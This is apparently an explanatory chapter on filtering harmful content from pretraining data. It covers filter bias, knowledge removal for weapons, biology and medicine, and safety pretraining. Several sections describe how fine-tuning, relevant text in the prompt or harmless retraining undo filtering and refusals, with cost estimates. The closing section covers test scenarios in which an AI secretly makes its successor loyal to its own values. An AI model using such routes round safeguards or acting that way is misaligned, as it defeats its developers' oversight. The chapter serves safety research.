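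A standard quality filter can fail badly on technical text. One widely used set of rules would have removed 80–88% of the text in Beam's web collections on mathematics, code and science, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. The team therefore sorted pages by subject first and chose separate rules for each subject. Before adopting a rule, they read some of the documents it would remove and some it would keep.

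### Whose text gets removed

Filters can also remove text about particular groups of people at unusually high rates. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers start from, and counted how often each filter removed a mention of a real person. The Shutterstock blocklist, which contains mostly sexual words, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The fastText classifier used to build Dolma removed 0.9% and 0.3%, respectively.

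Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, so some of the difference probably reflects sexual content that a developer would want to remove rather than mistakes by the filters.

The choice of filter also changes which text is removed. Another classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier had flagged. A quality filter modelled on Wikipedia removed 15% of the text but kept more than 90% of the sentences that other filters flagged as harmful. It also removed more mentions of men than of women, while the harm filters removed more mentions of women.

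In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers while people use it. They measured how often each system flagged sentences that mention gender or a region of the world. The table shows some of the results for two filters and two guardrails.

| Sentences mentioning | Shutterstock list | Dolma classifier | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard |
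|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 56.5% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 68.3% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 98.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the systems flag marginalised groups too often. Their results support this for the Shutterstock list and the guardrails, but less clearly for the other filters. The Dolma classifier treated men and women almost alike. A list of hateful terms flagged sentences about transgender people less often than sentences about cisgender people, because it contains few words aimed at transgender people.

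Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence they wanted to keep, which explained how an examiner scrapes a little skin from a wart to see the blood clots inside.

The filters also missed whole categories of possible harm. Among 257,210 sentences that passed all four filters, each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800. About a third of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property and another third for privacy, neither of which the filters were designed to detect. Another guardrail, MD-Judge, flagged 2,948 sentences for toxicity or offensive portrayals of people, which three of the filters are supposed to catch. But many of these flags may be false alarms, because the students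 would have kept much of the text that the guardrails flagged.

### Weighing the audit

The flag rates in the table are far too high for ordinary web text. In the earlier survey, the Shutterstock list removed only a few percent of mentions of people. According to its description of the method, the audit measured its rates on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. If so, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for men they add up to only 77%. The sample must therefore have included some sentences that no filter flagged, and it is unclear how many.

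Starting from flagged sentences also distorts comparisons between groups. Suppose two filters each flag 2% of all sentences about men and 4% of all sentences about women, and never flag the same sentence. Each filter then accounts for half of the flagged sentences about men and half of the flagged sentences about women, so the difference between the groups disappears. This might be why the Dolma classifier hardly distinguished between men and women in the audit, although in the earlier study it removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men.

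The students' figure of 88.5% has a similar problem. The team chose the 500 sentences to include many on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and a filter is more likely to be wrong about those. The figure therefore probably overstates how much of the flagged text in a real corpus is worth keeping, but estimating by how much would require a random sample.

The students also saw each sentence without its surrounding text. An advertisement for an escort service might come from a newspaper article about trafficking, which a developer might want to keep, or from the service's own website, which the developer might want to remove. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, for a kappa of 0.46. They also gave opposite reasons for very similar text. They marked some advertisements for sex work for removal because they treat women as commodities, and others for keeping because removing them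 would make sex workers less visible. Stranisci and colleagues call the exercise a first-pass audit and say that two annotators are too few to show how judgements vary between cultures.

The rates for Central America need a different explanation, because a list of sexual words would not normally match 99.3% of the sentences that mention Guatemala or Panama. Repeated text could produce this result. If 95 of 100 such sentences were copies of one sexual advertisement, the list would flag at least 95% of them. The copies would also explain why two guardrails flagged nearly everything while the Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1%, since each system would mostly be classifying the same passage.

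The audit describes no step for removing duplicates, and it includes any region with at least 50 sentences. Its confidence intervals for these rates also treat every sentence as independent, so repeated passages would make the results look more certain than they are. Removing near-duplicates with MinHash and recalculating the rates would be an easy way to test this explanation. Until someone does this, the Central American figures are weak evidence of bias against the region. The differences for women are more credible, because the earlier study used a different method and found differences in the same direction.

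### Why filters treat groups differently

Biased labels are one cause of these mistakes, and researchers knew about them well before the current filters. A 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others, cited by Stranisci and colleagues, found that annotators in existing datasets had labelled tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets, and that classifiers trained on these labels learned the same tendency. More labels from annotators with the same bias would not have helped. Later work found that classifiers also misjudge slurs that queer writers have reclaimed and use among themselves.

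Blocklists have no annotators, but people still choose the words on them. A 2021 study of a large web corpus found that the corpus's blocklist had removed non-pornographic text by queer people and sex educators. A word such as "sex" may be good evidence of pornography on most of the web but poor evidence on a page of health advice.

A filter can also remove groups unequally when every label is right. If pictures of women on the web are more often sexual than pictures of men, a perfect filter for sexual images will remove a larger share of the pictures of women. OpenAI suspected both causes when it examined the filters for DALL·E 2. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. When asked for pictures of "a ceo", a model trained on the original data mostly drew men, and one trained on the filtered data drew men almost exclusively.

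### Reweighting the data that remains

OpenAI offset this side effect by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes half of the cat photos and three quarters of the dog photos from a dataset that started with equal numbers of each. The remaining photos are two thirds cats and one third dogs, so counting each dog photo twice in training restores the balance.

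With real data, nobody can list every kind of image that a filter has made rarer. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the original and filtered datasets, to predict which dataset an image came from. If the probability that it came from the original is p, the image gets this weight:

weight = p / (1 − p)

An image with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, because images like it are four times as common in the original data as in the filtered data. Dogs made up half of the original photos and a third of the filtered ones, so p is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 and the weight is 1.5. For cats, p is about 0.43 and the weight is 0.75. A dog photo therefore counts twice as much as a cat photo, which restores the even split in the original data.

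If the classifier learned exactly which images the filter removes, it would give every remaining image the same weight, since the filter kept all of them. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that recognised broad categories of image but could not tell precisely which ones the filter would remove. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values.

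The same approach could in principle work for text, but it can only give more weight to documents that survived the filter. If a blocklist has removed most of the advice on women's sexual health, giving more weight to articles about female politicians will restore the number of mentions of women but not the advice. Reweighting is also meant to reproduce the original data, including any bias in it, and the unfiltered model still drew mostly male chief executives.

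A developer can instead narrow the filter so that it causes less imbalance. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added specific ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This left more images to train on and reduced the model's bias against generating pictures of women.

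## What a model loses when content is removed

Recall and precision measure what a filter does to the training data, not what happens to the model trained on the rest. That model may be unable to do something, or it may be able to but do it less often. An ordinary test can give the same score in both cases.

### Knowledge and conduct

Suppose a doctor tells a chatbot the wrong dose of a drug, and the chatbot does not object. It may lack the knowledge (the facts and skills a model can draw on) because it never learned the right dose. Or it may have learned the dose and gone along with the doctor anyway, which is a fault of conduct (what a model does with its knowledge). A model needs both knowledge and good conduct to tell users when they are wrong.

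To test whether a model lacks knowledge or has it but fails to produce it, researchers can rephrase the question or briefly train the model on unrelated text. Neither method supplies the answer, so if the model then answers correctly, it had already learned the information. If it answers correctly only when it reads the text that the filter removed, it probably lacked the knowledge.

### Weapons knowledge and the 33% reduction

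Chen and colleagues, whose filters for text about weapons were described in the previous section, trained pairs of models from scratch at Anthropic. In each pair, one model trained on unfiltered text and the other on filtered text, drawn from a larger pool so that both trained on the same number of examples. The best filter reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

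The team describes this drop of 2.9 percentage points as a 33% reduction. Each question had four options, so a model that guessed at random would get 25% right. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that level, and filtering removed a third of the difference:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The reduction is better measured from chance than from zero, because even a model with no relevant knowledge would score about 25%. Measured from zero, the reduction would be only about 9%. But the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, and two thirds of what the test could detect remained after filtering.

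Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. When the filter removed too much text, scores fell most on questions about ordinary chemistry and biology, presumably because the text that teaches these subjects most resembles the text about weapons.

The experiment is evidence about what the models knew, because they saw a few worked examples and then had to pick an option, which left little room for declining to answer. Chen and colleagues did not test whether later training would restore the lost knowledge, but they recommended testing it.

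### Deep Ignorance

EleutherAI ran that test in *Deep Ignorance* on text related to biological weapons. In the two-stage filter described earlier, a classifier checks the documents that a blocklist flags. For pretraining, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the total. In midtraining, one version again used only the blocklist and removed 9.36% of documents, while another added the classifier and removed 4.96%. The filtered models and an unfiltered comparison model each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

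The test questions covered biology that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model could have scored 46% by always picking the longest answer, so the team dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a harder format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed their scores on unrelated subjects.

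The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject.

| Test | Model trained on filtered data | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions alone | Low score | Low score |
| After fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text | Still low | Knowledge soon returns |
| After fine-tuning on papers about the removed subject | Improves, but stays below the unfiltered model | Soon matches the unfiltered model |
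| With the relevant text in the prompt | Nearly matches the unfiltered model | Does much worse |

The Wikipedia test most clearly distinguishes what a model knows from how it behaves. The model with circuit breaking regained the missing biology after training on unrelated articles. Those articles could not have taught it the biology, so circuit breaking must have hidden knowledge the model still had. The filtered models showed no such gain from the same articles, which suggests that they had never learned it.

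The last test used 1,000 questions that a language model had written from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance on the questions alone, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed facts without affecting the models' ability to read and reason, and it had not discouraged them from answering. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract to answer. But none of the defences worked when the team both fine-tuned a model on the removed subject and put the abstract in the prompt.

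EleutherAI points out that people who can find the dangerous text could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. A company that runs a model on its own servers could even use this weakness by giving the model access to a restricted library only in conversations with trusted users.

The team also tried adding model-written documents that contained incorrect biology. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the documents often raised the models' test scores. The team suspects that even incorrect text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

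### Removing words instead of documents

If a long biography of an explorer includes one paragraph on treating malaria, a filter for medical text that works on whole documents must either discard the biography or keep the paragraph. Short passages can matter because models learn from them too. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, learned some French from phrases quoted in those pages.

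Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine instead while preserving biology. In one version, the model could still read medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. This changes the formula for pretraining only slightly, to

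−Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the second version, called removal, a placeholder also replaced each medical token, so the model could not read it either.

After removal, the researchers' largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, which they described as a 7,000-fold slowdown. Filtering whole documents instead gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, while their biology scores fell slightly.

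The filtered models still answered health questions instead of saying that they didn't know, but they were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". A developer who filters out medicine could therefore make a model worse at correcting the doctor's dose without making it any less likely to discuss doses.

In a separate step, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models to refuse health questions and answer other requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused anything else. The model trained on filtered documents refused other requests almost as often as health questions.

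Token removal may make refusal easier because the model only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. This would work for refusing a whole subject but not for finer distinctions. In a separate test, the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so filtering might make it harder to train a model to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

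### Filtering with imperfect labels

Labelling tokens by hand would take far too long, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe, such as "references to health". They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, extended the label to suitable neighbouring tokens, and trained a small classifier on these labels. The classifier disagreed with the labels about 11% of the time, and the labels also contained mistakes.

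To test how classifier errors affect filtering, the researchers randomly reversed some of the classifier's decisions. Reversing one in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19% (0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.1 ≈ 0.19). Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, though each further increase had a smaller effect.

Their remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold and accept more false alarms. An aggressive filter can remove nearly all the medical text and most of the other text too, but a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains, though somewhat less well. This loss may matter to developers of large models, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that such models, when trained for long enough, benefit even from text that developers usually consider poor.

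The labels used to train the classifier can also be fairly crude. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at picking out medical tokens. A stronger classifier trained on a weaker one's token labels became more accurate than the weaker one, but the same approach failed for classifiers that label whole documents.

The reversed decisions were random, however, so they simulate label noise, not bias. A biased classifier might consistently overlook home remedies described in everyday words, and lowering the threshold would not help much if it gave those passages very low scores. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that some text may improve a model's medical abilities without looking medical.

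### The cost of restoring knowledge

People who download an openly released model can train it further, so it matters how much training would restore the lost knowledge. EleutherAI fine-tuned its filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the removed subject, and they still scored below the unfiltered model. Filtering resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the post-training defences did.

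Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack run costs about $50 in computing and that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100. The second figure may be too low, since EleutherAI's longest runs did not fully close the gap. EleutherAI expects suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The test and dataset it used cost their creators over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder still to assemble.

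That obstacle largely disappears when the data is public, as it is for most known proteins. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that predict hidden parts of a protein's sequence the way language models predict words. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models do not converse or refuse, so the experiment tests only knowledge.

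Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. One test measured how well a model ranked the effects of mutations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved equally with size.

Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all of the lost performance by fine-tuning on the removed proteins. At their prices, it cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters to match the unfiltered model at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins, about $15 for one with 650 million, and $47 to $79 for the largest. They trained each model only once, so the exact trend is uncertain. They also stress that a score on viral proteins does not measure how much harm somebody could do with the model.

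Recovering what was lost takes more resources in larger models, but it isn't clear how far that trend would protect much larger ones. In the protein study, larger models needed a larger share of their original training data to recover, but Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share.

Developers may be able to make missing knowledge harder to restore by doing more than filtering text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. For a model with a billion parameters, undoing this took over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as undoing filtering alone. Like the other experiments in this group, this one does not show what a model does with the knowledge it still has.

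### Unsafe pictures from safe ones

The image generators in *No Safe Dose* could still produce the unsafe images that filtering was supposed to prevent. The researchers trained the same kind of model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, in categories such as violence, nudity, hate and self-harm. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which tried to elicit unsafe images, and used a classifier to judge the results.

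| Training images | Share of pictures judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| 1.2% unsafe, as in the original collection | 20.6% |
| None flagged by the main classifier | 16.6% |
| None flagged by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Real web images, none flagged by the main classifier | 23.1% |

The training images were computer-generated in every row except the last. About 1% of the pictures made from the 1,000 harmless prompts were unsafe regardless of the training data, so filtering made a difference only when someone was trying to get an unsafe picture. None of these models had learned to refuse requests for unsafe pictures, so this was mainly a test of what they could generate.

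Missed images probably don't account for most of the 16.6%, since the other three classifiers, by majority vote, flagged only 1.0% of the images that the main classifier had passed. The component that interprets the prompt explains some of the rest. Replacing it with one trained to suppress unsafe concepts lowered the rate to 9.6%. The researchers infer, by ruling out alternatives, that the part of the model that draws the picture can combine elements of safe images into an unsafe one. They did not observe this process directly. The rate also depends on which classifier is used, since the four classifiers' figures for the same model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%.

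The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labelled safe. The cleanest model's share of unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, while the other models trained on about eight million images rose by only 4.4 to 6.0 points. The cleanest model was still the safest, but its lead over the model trained on 9.6% unsafe images shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

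Harmless fine-tuning had no such effect on EleutherAI's filtered language models. This may be because a model can't reconstruct the missing biology from unrelated Wikipedia articles, whereas training on attractive pictures improves a general skill that unsafe pictures also require. The image researchers similarly suggest that fine-tuning made the image models more capable and their pictures more realistic.

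### How a behaviour survives in harmless parts

A filter removes examples from the training data, but a model can produce combinations that were never in that data. An image generator that had learned 1,000 subjects and 1,000 actions from harmless pictures could attempt a million pairings, some of which would be cruel or threatening. For example, a filter would normally keep a harmless picture of somebody kneeling and a harmless picture of people laughing, but the model could combine the two to show a humiliation.

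The results by category fit this explanation. Nudity and sexual content in the output closely followed the share of unsafe images in the training data, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to it. The researchers suggest that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas humiliation depends on the meaning of a scene.

A model can learn to flatter users even if a developer deletes every conversation in which an assistant does so, because it still learns compliments from birthday messages, enthusiasm from advertisements and agreement from polite letters. It might combine these when a user asks to hear that a business plan is brilliant, and preference training that slightly favours agreement can make the combination common. The developer can't delete all of this other material without the model losing the ability to congratulate somebody or write an advertisement.

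A model cannot work out the right dose of an unusual drug from unrelated text such as birthday messages, so if only a few medical documents contain the dose, a model trained without them will not learn it. But a model can partly reconstruct some knowledge from related data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its score for ranking mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, still well below the score of the unfiltered model after the same fine-tuning.

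*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that language models can infer general knowledge from pieces of it scattered through their training data. It lists as an open question whether models could, in practice, gain dangerous abilities from text that a filter has approved. If they could, even a filter that caught every dangerous document would not remove all of the danger.

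### Broad domains and narrow behaviours

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. The report cites *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering works for broad domains, and that claim has held up reasonably well. The later protein study also found a selective loss of knowledge, although the loss was easy to reverse.

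EleutherAI's paper offers some evidence for the second half. The team tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could also get harmful answers from them. EleutherAI conjectures that toxicity and compliance with harmful requests require no precise knowledge, while scientific facts come from a small subset of documents. This fits the account of recombination above, but the two projects used different models, filters and tests, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

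Bengio and colleagues cite two studies as evidence about narrower behaviours, but one of them tested biological models' knowledge of viruses. That study is better evidence that knowledge can return after filtering than that behaviours are hard to filter out.

The judgement also combines two distinctions, one between broad and narrow targets and one between knowledge and behaviour. The protein study helps separate them because it varied only the breadth of the filter. In the 650-million-parameter models, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but had only about 1.6 times the effect on predicting viral proteins. Narrower filters mainly affected the families of viruses they removed. A developer can therefore remove a narrow body of knowledge if the remaining data does not supply it in another form.

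The breadth of the filter therefore seems to matter less than whether the remaining data contains the parts of what was removed. A broad filter is more likely to catch every document that contains a fact, which may be one reason EleutherAI's models came closer to chance than Anthropic's. A broader filter for flattery would have to remove much ordinary politeness. A more direct test would remove a subject from one copy of a corpus and a behaviour from another, delete the same amount of text from each, and give the two resulting models the same further training. None of these teams has run that experiment.

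## Whether a model should see bad examples

Developers still commonly delete harmful text before training, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* illustrates. But in several experiments, models trained only on clean text behaved worse than models that had also seen harmful text, especially when the harmful text came with an explanation or a warning.

### Four premises for removal

The argument for deleting bad examples has four premises:

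1. Models imitate what they read.
2. A filter can find the bad examples.
3. The model loses nothing it needs when they are gone.
4. Later training will not bring the fault back.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that models imitate bad examples. The researchers trained models with a billion parameters on cleaned web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for racist and obscene posts. They had the models continue prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of harmless and hateful statements, and scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The model trained on web text alone averaged 41.4, and a model trained with 10% 4chan text averaged 49.5.

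The experiments on weapons knowledge showed that filters can keep some specialised knowledge out of a model. That knowledge stays out unless somebody later supplies it. Rudeness and flattery are harder to keep out, because a model can construct them from what it learns in harmless text.

Removing bad examples may still limit the damage if a fault comes back. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this in a small artificial system where every task had a wanted and an unwanted version. Models saw varying amounts of the unwanted versions in pretraining and were then trained on the wanted ones. When later training taught a model the unwanted version of one task, the change spread further to other tasks if pretraining had contained more of the unwanted versions. The ratio of the change in other tasks to the change in the retrained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. The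 researchers considered it too expensive to repeat the test by training large language models from scratch.

Most of the dispute is over the remaining premise, that a model needs nothing in the bad examples.

### Why a model might need them

Somebody who doesn't know a word is a slur may use it without meaning harm. Li and colleagues argue that a model can produce toxic text for a similar reason, and that later training can suppress toxicity more easily if the model already represents it clearly.

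Their argument depends on how models store concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's internal numbers, and developers can steer the model by shifting those numbers away from the direction for toxicity while it writes. But a model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and steering away from one concept disturbs others. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement. If concept i has the direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, its entanglement is

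Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j.

An entanglement of 0 means that a direction overlaps with no other, and 1 means that it coincides with another direction or its exact opposite. The team trained toy models that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data had the highest entanglement, which fell as the team added more examples of them.

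The effect in the billion-parameter models was small. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity recognised toxic statements about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in a model trained with 25% 4chan text. But the most accurate classifiers also improved, which matters because steering relies on the parts of the model that those classifiers read.

The table compares the model trained on web text alone with the one trained with 10% 4chan text. RealToxicityPrompts is a second dataset, made of unfinished sentences that models tend to complete with toxic text.

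| Treatment | ToxiGen, web only | ToxiGen, with 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, web only | RealToxicityPrompts, with 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

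The 4chan model started out more toxic but ended up less toxic after every treatment. However, steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and strong steering harmed the 4chan model more. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the other model, since these do about equal damage. In that comparison, the 4chan model was still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but the two were about even on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO results are better evidence, because the 4chan model became much less toxic on both tests with almost no extra damage.

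With more than 10% 4chan text, steering became less effective again, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. Their web text came from an already filtered collection, so they compared 10% toxic text with almost none. Ordinary web text may already contain enough toxic text for a model to learn the concept.

### Rewriting and tagging harmful text

A developer can also keep the information in a harmful page without training the model to imitate the page. The *Safety Pretraining* team did this for a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

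1. Two classifiers scored each web page from 0 (safe) to 5. The team used the higher score, so that one classifier could catch what the other missed.
2. A language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, explaining why the content was sensitive. It used 12 kinds of prompt, for formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures.
3. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful. The assistant declines, explains why and, where appropriate, suggests an alternative.
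4. A language model turned these dialogues into educational articles, so that the moral reasoning also appeared outside conversations.
5. Software inserted a warning marker at random positions in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length. When the finished model writes, a search method called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations. It drops the half that are most likely to lead to the marker and picks the most probable of the rest.

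One of the pages was a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. The excerpt in the paper mentions neither Duluth nor 1920, so rewriting can lose facts as well as add context. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) applies the same idea to 4chan, using a language model to rewrite posts from 100,000 discussions to remove the abuse but keep any useful knowledge.

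*Safety Pretraining* fine-tuned all its pretrained models to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests, after which they refused almost all such requests. Differences between the models appeared when it fine-tuned them again on school mathematics, which is harmless but weakened their refusals.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with after mathematics training |
|---|---|
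| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| Warning markers added as well | about 8% |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model slightly worse than not filtering. The team's explanation is that a model that never sees harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. Another possibility is that the safest pages were less varied.

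Each later row adds to the one before, so the table does not show, for example, how well moral education would work without the refusals. The markers had to be in the pretraining data to have their full effect. When the team added them only during fine-tuning, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests. SafeBeam also gives no protection when somebody downloads the model and generates text without it. EleutherAI's tests of models from this project, described in the previous section, found no consistent resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

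An older tagging method puts a sentence before each training text that says whether the text is toxic, and later prompts the model for a non-toxic post. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this cut toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

Tags might be most useful when one example teaches something good and something bad, such as dangerous medical advice in fluent German. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model learn the German but not the advice. They invented a token for a quarantine mode and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that described AI systems behaving badly in this mode and well at all other times. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with the token in its instructions, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21% of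 the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on the documents, and it still picked up writing styles such as German.

The method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion or 550 billion parameters. Instructions resembling those used in fine-tuning could also bring back the bad behaviour even when the token was absent. Telling the model during fine-tuning that it was an assistant that gives harmful advice, then leaving out that instruction afterwards, was simpler and worked at least as well.

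### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, some of the *Safety Pretraining* researchers tested when to introduce these measures by training models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They started the models on only safe pages and added the rewritten pages, refusals and markers after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. The best starting point depended on how they generated text from the models and what they tested.

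| Test | Safest starting point |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generation, straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary generation, after mathematics training | about 20% |
| SafeBeam, in both of these tests | 0% |
| SafeBeam, against prompts optimised to defeat refusals | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary generation, the models that saw only safe pages were the least safe right after pretraining, which agrees with the earlier result. The researchers suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language. SafeBeam, they suggest, instead needs a strong association between the marker and harmful text, which takes longer to build. They did not test either explanation.

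Models that started later also saw fewer rewritten pages and refusals, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from quantity. But quantity alone cannot explain the results, because the models that saw the most were not always the safest. Average scores on general tests were between 35.6% and 37.2% for all four schedules, so a developer can choose a schedule mainly based on safety.

### Stories about AI systems

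Much of the writing about AI on the web describes systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. A model told that it is an AI assistant might therefore predict that it will do the same. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the developers' intentions.

To test the idea, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give the successor the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Sources such as articles and podcasts supplied 2,671 of the questions. For each of these, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar choice and acted well, and about as many in which it acted badly. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether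 any effect extended beyond the situations in the training data.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of data. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed any document that named an AI company or a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, or that mentioned a robot or similar entity along with a word such as "kills". The other models were trained on unfiltered text, either alone or with about 1% of the new documents added. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. It includes some models that received the new documents only late in training. The last column shows the result after post-training, with the models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

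| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misbehaving AI added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misbehaving AI added after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
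| Well-behaved AI added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Well-behaved AI added after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% may mean it had hardly any preference. The rise to 51% is also weak evidence that bad stories do harm, particularly as the textbook questions showed no change. The results from the late additions are more convincing, because those models chose the misaligned action well over half the time.

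The benefit of adding stories about well-behaved AI carried over to the textbook questions. Adding the stories and also filtering the data gave 7% after post-training, only two points better than adding the stories alone. In many of the added documents, the AI considers the misaligned action and rejects it, so the model reads about bad conduct together with reasons to avoid it. The comparison therefore does not show that models should read only about good conduct.

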